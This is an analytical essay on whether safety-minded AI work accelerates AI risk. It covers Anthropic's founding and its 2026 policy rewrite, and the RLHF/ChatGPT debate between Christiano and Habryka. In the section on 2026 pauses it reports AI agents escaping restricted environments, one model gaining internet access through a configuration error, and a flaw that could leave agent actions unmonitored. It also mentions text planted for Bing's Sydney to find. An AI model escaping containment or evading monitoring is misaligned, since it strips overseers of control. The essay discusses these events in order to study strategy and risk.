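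The value of a lead also depends on how hard safety is, which Anthropic did not claim to know. If existing methods are nearly sufficient, who leads matters less. If no method can work, a lead is useful only for stopping and warning everyone else. Anthropic expected to contribute most in the intermediate case, where a lot of research would be enough to make AI safe and a few extra months could determine whether it gets done.

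None of the four reasons requires a company to be in first place, since it could do most of this research from a few months behind. The argument for staying in front came later, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar worry about critics among common arguments against trying to slow AI, namely that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones get there first.

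Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company builds the first dangerous system and 40% if a reckless one does. A safety team that raises the careful company's chance of being first by five percentage points lowers the overall risk by one point. In the example built on Soares's 25-year lines of research, a three-month speed-up raised the risk by one point. A team that did both would have left the risk unchanged. If it had raised the careful company's chance by ten points with the same speed-up, it would have lowered the risk by one point overall.

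### Racing, leaks and misplaced trust

A careful builder can still cause a catastrophe, and if MIRI is right about the danger, it hardly matters who builds first. But few people outside MIRI are this confident, and someone who thinks the builder's choices could halve the risk has good reason to care who the builder is. Every company can use this argument, though, and if they all believe they are the careful ones, each will hurry to build before the others.

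A company usually has to race to gain a lead. According to the journalist Karen Hao, when Amodei was at OpenAI he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to gain time for safety before others caught up. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once for GPT-3, when students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury.

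The lead was hard to keep. In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published research on scaling laws, which showed how performance improves as models, data and computing power grow. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 that June, and DeepMind then put more resources into language models. Competitors only needed to see that the approach worked, and a company can't hide that if it wants customers.

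A company can lengthen its lead without racing by slowing the spread of its own work. It can publish less and protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Good security is one of the better ways for a safety team to help by this criterion, because it extends the lead without making any model more capable, but it is difficult. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's 2026 policy lists protection against theft by states as a recommendation for the whole industry, after an earlier version had made it a commitment. A government that can copy the weights may catch up as soon as it has copied them.

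The remaining worry is that caution may not last. A safety team's work on a company's models, and the lead it helped create, remain after the team is gone. If the company later becomes reckless, that work will have helped put a reckless company in front. Critics say Anthropic is already becoming less cautious. A forum discussion, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advances on the frontier. An impression is weaker evidence than a promise, but in 2026 Anthropic also changed a written policy.

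### The February rewrite

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if growth outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

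Anthropic gave fuller reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so the results were little help in persuading others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for stronger models might also be impossible for a single company to put in place. For instance, the highest security level in one widely used standard was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

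The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors can already make such a case, it will delay until it meets their standard. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

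Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead makes the who-leads criterion company policy. But with several strong competitors, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that none is close, and without that evidence it doesn't have to delay. Anthropic also judges its own lead, and a company that doesn't want to wait has a reason to think the lead is small. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive under the old policy, which discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold that would burden the company.

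This promise may soon apply. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that a model could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests that Anthropic's models are near this level. But OpenAI says it has an automated research intern, which makes it hard for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that it is alone at this level.

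People who followed the change disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Williams and Freund conclude that the old commitments were always conditional, because an exception in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy began with strong safeguards and allowed weaker ones if rivals fell short, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or Anthropic is clearly ahead. The new policy did not lower any safeguard already in place.

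Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he admits that it had been easy to think Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but would rather it admit this now than quietly break them later.

Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive about the new policy, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that could push governments to act. Publishing a report that admits high risk, while carrying on, will not have the same effect.

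The rewrite's implications for safety teams depend on why people trusted Anthropic. Those who wanted it in front because it would stop alone, whatever its rivals did, no longer have that reason. Anthropic does still promise in writing to stop when it is well ahead, which is all that others expected, but it can easily change that promise. It had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

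### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their work in the summer and autumn. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had also paused some training in the summer, and it shelved a planned release in September. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

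These decisions show that companies will accept some delay while competitors are close. A strict reading of the race model would predict less, because the leader in that model cuts its precautions until it can only just stay in front. OpenAI also used its pause to repair real weaknesses, through which the agents had found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause is weaker evidence that anyone would use a lead to make AI safer. Eleven days is about 6% of a six-month lead, and OpenAI used them to fix its security, not to find out whether its models had safe goals. It also paused after a failure that it could hardly ignore, since a company whose agents have attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to control them, even if it cares little about catastrophe. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation,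 had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

A company that shelves a release loses money and customers but doesn't necessarily lose any of its lead, because it can keep using the model to build the next one. Pauses at several companies may not change who leads either. If two rivals both pause for two weeks, transformative AI may arrive two weeks later while the lead stays the same. That would be good judging by arrival date and neutral judging by who leads.

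Better evidence would be a company that is clearly ahead, has had no accident, and stops long enough for a rival to close much of the gap. No company has done this in 2026. *Stopping dangerous AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests preparations that outsiders could look for in the meantime: a commitment to slow down and not compete near the end, ways for a company to let others verify what it is doing, and agreements to share the benefits so that losing the race matters less. In the race model, such agreements would lower e.

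### The founding of Anthropic

In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic, saying that they would put safety first. Many people who worried about AI gave them money and recommended the company to engineers. The case is hard to judge because the founders had helped make large language models work. By Anthropic's account, members of its founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3.

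GPT-3 already existed when Anthropic was founded, so it was not a result of the founding, though critics often count it against the company. The founding did add another developer at the frontier, which attracted investment and put pressure on others. Judged by arrival date, this addition was almost certainly harmful. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, accepts that the company makes advanced AI arrive sooner. The size of the effect is much less clear, because the founders might have done similar work at OpenAI, and some of the investors' money would have gone to other AI companies.

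One argument for a large effect comes from the forum exchange about METR's influence. One participant said that people worried about safety did only a small part of all work on AI capabilities, but a much larger part of the work by people who expected AGI, and that this is how they came to help create the leading companies. The other thought that creating those companies should count as capabilities work too, in which case the safety community would have done a very significant share of all the decade's capabilities work. He added that Anthropic's staff took ideas such as self-improving AI more seriously than most researchers did, and that this helped the company catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind.

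Defenders reply that others would have done the same work later, so even a large share of it could have had a small counterfactual effect. Critics answer that the wait could have been long, since Google's leaders were slow to back large language models until ChatGPT appeared, and Chinese investors would not have funded such an expensive project before anyone had shown that it could make money. This makes a delay of a year or more plausible for GPT-3. The argument is weaker for Anthropic, because by 2021 the method was public and OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3.

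Anthropic's founding looks better at first when judged by takeoff speed. Money that Anthropic spent in its early years may have used up some of the overhang, so that part of the lost time was regained later. But if late time has begun, any further speed-up from Anthropic shortens it. An extra competitor also makes it harder for anyone to stop. The founding therefore probably did harm by this measure too, unless Anthropic's influence brings about a slowdown that would not otherwise have happened. A legal speed limit like the one Amodei proposes could make up for a lot of earlier acceleration.

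Judged by who leads, the founding had mixed effects. It gave a company that many people consider more careful a good chance of being first, but it also added a competitor and probably shortened OpenAI's lead. The race model allows a rough comparison of these effects. With e = 1, µ = 4 and capabilities known to everyone, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 23% to 32%. A newcomer that wins a third of the time would have to be more careful than the model assumes to bring the overall risk back to 23%. Its risk when it wins could be no more than about 5%, a sixth of the risk when either of the other teams wins.

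That standard is high, and the true one may be higher, because in this model extra care would make the newcomer less likely to win. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the other teams also become safer. If the newcomer's example led all three teams to cut their risk by about 28%, the founding would break even without the newcomer being any safer than its rivals. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is the best evidence of such an effect, though most of these frameworks are voluntary, and the 2026 rewrite may encourage other companies to weaken theirs.

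The comparison also depends on what the founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have kept both a longer lead and a larger group of senior people arguing for caution. By this criterion, that could have been better than two companies racing each other. This assumes they would have won the arguments that mattered, and the dispute that made them leave is some evidence that they would have lost.

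## RLHF and ChatGPT judged by each criterion

Few people have tried to estimate how much the founding of Anthropic affected the pace of AI. The effects of RLHF and ChatGPT are easier to judge because Christiano and Habryka, who disagree about them, both gave estimates in weeks.

### From video clips to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it on people's judgements of its behaviour, and he expected this to eventually fail in ways that researchers should study. But most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took little interest in how the method might fail. After joining OpenAI full-time in 2017, he set out to show that the method was practical. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people instead of simulated ones.

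Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. A reward model learned to predict the choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. The AI then practised to earn as much predicted reward as it could. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task nobody knew how to write a reward for by hand. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to papers from 2012 and 2014, and describe their own contribution as making it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

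The next step was to apply RLHF to language models. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project with RLHF in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of his colleagues began applying it to products, and he left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

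Their work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then applied RLHF using the contractors' rankings of the model's outputs. People preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

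John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the last step in a 2024 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, and his team began to build a chat assistant on it. GPT-4 finished training that August, and Schulman said its first fine-tuned versions were so exciting that people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. The team later combined the chat data with the InstructGPT data, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster.

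### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. A 0.3% speedup over four years saves a little over four days, which fits his guess that he brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought this probably placed him among the hundred people who had sped up AI most, though not the top ten.

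In early 2023, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT accounted for about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of this. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He argued that if ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion, then GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and many other things could account for at least as much, and these amounts would add up to far more than the total. He later granted that this was not quite right, because independent influences partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically move the total by only $100 billion.

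They also used different totals. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He thought this increase would bring AGI closer by one or two weeks if it lasted, and by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

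Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as important per dollar as average AI investment, because much of it would go directly towards AGI. If progress were strictly proportional to investment, a 2% to 5% increase for one year would save 7 to 18 days. Multiplying by three to five gives 3 to 13 weeks. Habryka's range is higher because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. The two men nearly agreed on the amount of money, so most of the gap between their estimates comes from how they converted it into time.

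Christiano also thought it mattered how soon the extra investment would have come without ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush on its own, then ChatGPT brought $10 billion a year of investment forward by four months, or about $3.3 billion.

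This argument is strong for the decision to release ChatGPT, since GPT-4 already existed by then. It is weaker for RLHF, because OpenAI also used its instruction-following methods on GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4 might also have impressed people less.

### What made ChatGPT succeed

Habryka argued that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success because it was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Some developers had used GPT-3 since 2020, but it hadn't caused anything like the same excitement. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was built for conversation and easy for anyone to try, and that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

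OpenAI had sold two models that allowed a rough comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences on similar tasks. Another participant had found the older model unimpressive in dialogue and ChatGPT much better from the first day. Neither observation is conclusive, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or other things between models. The older model also learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning step.

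Ouyang and colleagues offer better evidence. About 73% of the time, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model trained only to imitate human examples. This makes it hard to argue that imitation worked nearly as well, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers were sending. But it doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a chatbot trained only by imitation if no better one had been released.

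A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may also care more about its worst answers than its average one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, appeared in February 2023 and soon became notorious for aggressive replies. The blogger Gwern guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF. Habryka thought this suggested that RLHF was what made a chatbot sellable.

One commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, a fault the commenter had not seen in text-davinci-002 or an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it. He offered a bet, expecting much worse failures than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting text for it to find, so it faced attacks that ChatGPT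 did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because it differed from ChatGPT in so many ways and the explanations of its training are guesses.

Schulman's account partly supports Christiano. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with the tools OpenAI sold to the public. Schulman thought they could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning if they had been able to fine-tune GPT-3.5. A single round of training on human writing would not have been enough, so they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and the model trained on the corrected versions. He also thought an earlier OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning would have been "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat interface, though it was worse at facts and at recognising its own limits.

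The chat format also made the training work better. The contractors who wrote and judged answers for InstructGPT had to decide what it meant to complete a text helpfully, which is vague. They had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the chat model learned more consistent behaviour. Some faults also took few examples to fix. Schulman told Patel that about 30 were enough to mostly eliminate false claims in early versions' answers, such as having sent an email or called an Uber. Because the format helped the training, it is hard to divide the credit for ChatGPT between RLHF and the interface, and Habryka's estimate that RLHF deserves at least half looks too confident.

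### Whether others would have built it

Researchers have since found several ways to do without parts of RLHF. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), published seven months before ChatGPT, describes one that uses written comments. A model drafts an answer, a person comments on it, and the model produces several revisions. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the comment, and the model trains on the chosen revisions. In a test of removing offensive words from sentences, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, while versions with about a billion parameters almost always failed. The ability to use written feedback thus seems to depend more on model size than on earlier RLHF.

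*InstructionCP* (2024) lists three later methods that train on people's preferences without first learning a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely. Identity Policy Optimization also learns from pairs of answers, but makes fewer assumptions about how people choose between them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization only needs to know whether each answer is good or bad. These methods show that RLHF's separate reward model can be replaced, but they still rely on human preferences. They also came after ChatGPT had shown how useful such training was, so they are poor evidence of what researchers would have done in 2022 without RLHF.

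Habryka argued that nobody else was about to build RLHF, because no other company focused on capabilities had set it up. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano thought that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety and might have decided not to work on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would make AI easier to sell. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

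In a later interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said that RLHF was "mostly a case of acceleration", meaning that he did something early that would have happened anyway. It is hard to believe that companies with billions of dollars at stake would have ignored it for long. Without his work, though, it might have arrived a year or so later, since the basic approach had existed for years before anyone applied it to large neural networks.

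If others would soon have developed RLHF, its benefits for safety would also have come soon without Christiano. He hoped it would lead to harder work, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge answers they could not check alone. He expected such methods to start working on models of about 7 billion parameters, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. The criticism he finds most persuasive is that he could have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He still thinks starting early was valuable, and notes that most contributions to science only make things happen sooner. The same is true of the harm, so a defender who counts the earlier benefits can't dismiss the earlier harm as inevitable.

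### Three verdicts

Judged by arrival date, ChatGPT did harm if it sped up AI by two weeks, which is within Christiano's range, or by twelve weeks, which is within Habryka's. With the hypothetical 4% chance of AGI per year used for Soares's 25-year lines of research, two weeks adds about 0.15 percentage points to the risk of failure, and twelve weeks adds about 0.9.

The result by takeoff speed depends on how much of the lost time comes back later. Christiano estimated about half, and he gave Patel a similar figure for a slowdown in 2023. On that estimate, ChatGPT removed twice as much early time as it took off the arrival date. If it moved arrival two weeks earlier, people lose four early weeks and gain two late ones.

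The table also combines the two criteria, using the late-time weight w, the number of early weeks that one late week is worth.

| | Arrival 2 weeks sooner | Arrival 12 weeks sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Early time lost | 4 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Late time gained | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Judged by arrival date | Harmful (2 weeks lost) | Harmful (12 weeks lost) |
| Judged by takeoff speed | Helpful (2 late weeks gained) | Helpful (12 late weeks gained) |
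| Both combined, w = 1.5 | Harmful (worth −1 early week) | Harmful (worth −6 early weeks) |
| Both combined, w = 3 | Helpful (worth +2 early weeks) | Helpful (worth +12 early weeks) |
| Judged by who leads | Depends on OpenAI's gain and its rivals' response | Depends on the same things |

In all but the last row, raising the estimate from two weeks to twelve makes the harm or benefit six times as large but doesn't turn one into the other. Changing the criterion or the weight can turn harm into benefit. Christiano and Habryka could therefore have settled their factual dispute and still disagreed about whether OpenAI should have released ChatGPT.

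Schulman favours gradual progress, as do people who judge by takeoff speed. He told Patel that he hoped companies would keep releasing models that were each slightly better than the last, because holding everything back could lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". Christiano argued that if ChatGPT had not drawn public attention to AI, GPT-4 or its successor probably would have, and that the later people noticed AI, the less time they would have had before it became dangerous.

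Even so, Christiano told Patel that the attention ChatGPT drew was probably bad on balance, though he was not very sure. Governments had begun to prepare for AI by 2023, so he thought time had become too valuable to lose even if half of it came back. He considered the harm much smaller than that of speeding up AI in general. In the table's terms, he thought w was below 2 for time in 2023, because the early weeks were already worth a good deal.

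Others questioned whether ChatGPT had left people better prepared. In another 2023 discussion, one participant argued that without ChatGPT the public would have become alarmed later, at about the same level of AI capability, while the race between companies might never have become so intense. Another thought that a slower series of releases might have let people get used to AI without becoming alarmed. If the alarm leads to better policy, ChatGPT did some good that the table leaves out, since it covers only time.

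### OpenAI's gain and the new competition

To judge ChatGPT by who leads, we need to compare OpenAI's gain with the effect on its competitors. OpenAI gained users, money and a clear lead in products, but its lead in models is less certain. At some point before ChatGPT, Google probably had the world's most powerful language model, PaLM, but had not released it as a product. One participant in the 2023 discussions thought Google was only about six months from releasing something of its own.

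Habryka worried more about this effect than about the weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leading AI companies of the time, and thought regulation would be harder once both had committed to AI. A reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so Google and Microsoft might support regulation that slowed everyone. Such regulation could also protect OpenAI's position, but it would do little to encourage the companies to take more care than the rules require.

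The verdict depends on how much safer OpenAI is than its rivals and how much the new competition reduced every company's care, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if OpenAI builds the first dangerous system and 40% if anyone else does. If ChatGPT raised OpenAI's chance of being first from 30% to 45%, the overall risk falls from 37% to 35.5%. If competition also added one percentage point to the risk whoever is first, the total is 36.5%, and ChatGPT still did some good. If it added three points, the total is 38.5%, and ChatGPT did harm. If OpenAI is no more careful than Google, improving its chance of being first doesn't lower the risk, and ChatGPT's only effect is the added risk from competition.

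This calculation doesn't use the arrival date. A two-week shift in that date could come with a larger change in the order of the companies than a twelve-week shift. RLHF does little to favour a careful company, because anyone can use it. Christiano agreed with Patel that alignment methods are useful even to authoritarian governments, which today must rely on large numbers of people to carry out their orders. The company that benefits most from a published method may be the one with the most computing power.

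ChatGPT also brought in richer competitors, which probably made it harder to reach the agreement that Schulman's own safety plan calls for. He told Patel that if AGI came very soon, the companies would probably need to agree on limits to training and deployment, and that this might be possible because so few of them could train the largest models. The added competition seems to me the greatest harm ChatGPT did by this criterion, and OpenAI's lead would have to be very valuable to make up for it.

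### When the facts change the sign

The verdict by takeoff speed depends on the assumption that half of the lost time is regained, and regained late. A participant in the 2023 discussions described two extreme cases in which this fails. If only the price of computing power determines when AGI arrives, then OpenAI's work made language models appear sooner without moving the date of AGI, so people gained time to study them. If AGI depends only on new ideas, and each idea takes about the same time to find once the previous one is found, then getting language models earlier brings AGI forward by the same amount, and none of the lost time is regained. The participant thought the real world was closer to the second case.

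The investment ChatGPT attracted could add to the harm. Suppose ChatGPT brought the start of late time forward by four weeks, and the resulting data centres and chip factories shorten late time by three weeks. Dangerous AI then arrives seven weeks sooner, and ChatGPT was harmful by both arrival date and takeoff speed. Christiano similarly told Patel that he thought a pause in 2023 would be good overall, but bad if companies kept building chips and data centres during it.

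Christiano expected time lost to RLHF to come back especially quickly, so it may also come back too early to lengthen late time. Suppose four weeks were lost to RLHF in 2022 and two of them came back by 2024. Late time would then start and end two weeks sooner and be no longer than before. That is harmful judged by arrival date and makes no difference judged by takeoff speed.

The factual dispute is therefore also about whether the effect lasts. Christiano's estimate is small partly because he thinks GPT-4 would soon have had the same effect, in which case ChatGPT's influence should have faded. Habryka's is large partly because he expects the money to go directly towards AGI and the race to intensify. Both effects are more likely to last into late time and shorten it. Someone persuaded by Habryka should therefore move from two weeks to twelve and also expect less of that time to come back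 as late time. If none does, twelve weeks of early time are lost with no late time gained, and the verdict by takeoff speed is no longer favourable.

### The larger charge

Christiano thinks the more serious argument against people like him is that they helped train language models at all, not that they worked on RLHF. Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure to train and use large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences, later pushed for GPT-3. A safety team can therefore speed up AI by building systems for its research, even if nobody sells the alignment technique.

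The numbers are also much larger. The participant who described the two extreme cases guessed that without OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 and invest in RLHF, something like ChatGPT would have taken another three to seven years. He was not confident and asked for better estimates. If the true figure is three years and half of that time is regained late in AGI development, AGI arrives 18 months sooner and people gain 18 months in that late period. If none is regained, AGI arrives three years sooner and people gain no late time.

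One reply was that those years would have been little use, because most alignment research done before anyone understood language models would have led nowhere. The participant agreed that this was the right question, but expected AGI to follow language models after a fairly predictable interval, whenever language models arrived. In that case, developing them sooner gives researchers no extra time to study them before AGI.

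It is also unclear how much of this safety-minded people caused. Christiano pointed out that Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment invented the transformer, the design on which these models are based. Alec Radford at OpenAI then introduced the method of training it on large amounts of text, which also had no connection to alignment. People worried about safety did play a leading part in the decision to spend far more on scaling the method up. But they are responsible for any harm from that decision mainly as builders of GPT-3, and it would be a mistake to count that harm against RLHF.

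## Whether the disagreement is about values or predictions

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates about ChatGPT differ by weeks, but both want to lower the chance of a catastrophe for its own sake, as does almost everyone else in this dispute. People watch arrival date, takeoff speed and who leads mostly because they expect that chance to rise or fall with them.

People can change their position because their predictions change, even if their values don't. Christiano judges speed-ups after GPT-3 more harshly than earlier ones, and MIRI now seeks a halt instead of relying on technical research, but both still aim to avoid a catastrophe. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about slowing AI down, but says he still shares their principles and doubts their empirical claims. This is weaker evidence that the disagreement is about predictions than it looks,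 because the principles he lists, such as using evidence and setting priorities by scale, leave open how much later generations matter.

### Predictions behind each criterion

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs OpenAI's strategy, ends with a list of likely sources of disagreement, all of them predictions. The list covers how hard alignment is, whether sudden jumps in capability are avoidable, and whether today's companies are more careful than later ones will be. It also covers whether the overhang will grow, whether people can slow AI without adding to the overhang, and what coordination would take.

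Four predictions do most to determine which stand-in a person chooses:

| Question | Judges by arrival date | Judges by takeoff speed | Judges by who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment? | It needs decades | Experiments on powerful systems can solve it | A few extra months could be enough |
| When does useful safety work happen? | Early as well as late, often in sequence | Mostly near the end | Near the end, at the leading company |
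| Will a leader slow down? | Not for long enough | Only if others do too | Yes, if its lead is long enough |
| Does coordination get harder with time? | No, it takes years to build | Yes, as more companies catch up | Yes, so one company's choices matter more |

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* offers an analogy that shows how much can depend on the second question. In it, environmentalists expect to have solar power ready by 2045, but an oil company invents a fuel that will put every major city underwater by 2031. They would be angry however nice a statement the company put out. But the analogy works only if better oil does nothing for solar power. OpenAI argued that having AI systems to work with speeds up alignment research and helps society adjust.

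In a forum debate about Anthropic's founders, one participant similarly explained why people choose different criteria. People who see alignment as a theoretical problem, separate from any particular AI system, want more years before advanced AI arrives and care little about takeoff speed. Those who think researchers can only solve it by working on the systems themselves care more about a slow takeoff. He held the second view, and couldn't imagine a method of alignment that would work regardless of the kind of AI. He still supported funding for the theorists, in case he was wrong.

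Many people hold a mixture of these predictions. For example, no column of the table fits someone who expects alignment to take decades and coordination to get harder. That person has to estimate the chance of survival directly.

### Two worlds

One commenter on the LessWrong post compared two imaginary worlds. In the hard world, alignment is very difficult and the technology allows a fast takeoff. People there have a 0% chance of survival if companies accelerate and a 1% chance if they don't. In the tricky world, alignment is merely tricky and overhangs have a large effect on progress. The chance of survival there is 50% with acceleration and 5% without.

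If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives a 25% chance of survival and restraint gives 3%. More generally, if the tricky world has probability p, acceleration is better when

50p > 5p + (1 − p),

which means p must be above 1/46, or about 2%. By these numbers, even someone who is 97% sure that alignment is very hard should want companies to accelerate.

But the commenter invented the numbers, and the answer depends heavily on them. If acceleration raises the chance of survival by G percentage points in the tricky world and lowers it by L points in the hard one, then acceleration is better when p, the probability of the tricky world, is above L/(L + G).

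| Survival in the tricky world, with and without acceleration | Survival in the hard world, with and without acceleration | Chance of the tricky world needed to favour acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 5% | 0% and 1% | 2% |
| 50% and 40% | 0% and 1% | 9% |
| 10% and 5% | 0% and 1% | 17% |
| 50% and 5% | 0% and 20% | 31% |
| 50% and 40% | 0% and 10% | 50% |
| 40% and 50% | 0% and 1% | No chance is high enough |

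The 5% is the least convincing of the four figures. If alignment is merely tricky, it is hard to see why restraint would fail 19 times out of 20, unless the overhang makes a later takeoff almost unsurvivable. The 1% also holds only if restraint rarely leads to a successful halt, and halt advocates hope it will lead to one.

The example also combines two questions, how hard alignment is and how much overhangs matter. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. If alignment is tricky, acceleration raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points where overhangs matter and lowers it by ten where they don't, because there it only uses up time. If alignment is hard, acceleration lowers the chance by one point whether or not overhangs matter. Averaged over the four combinations, acceleration lowers the chance of survival by half a point.

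A safety team has a far smaller effect than a company's whole strategy, but that need not change the verdict. If the gains and losses from the team's work are a thousandth as large in each world, the required probability stays the same. This calculation counts only survival, so people who disagree about the result disagree about predictions.

### Living people and later generations

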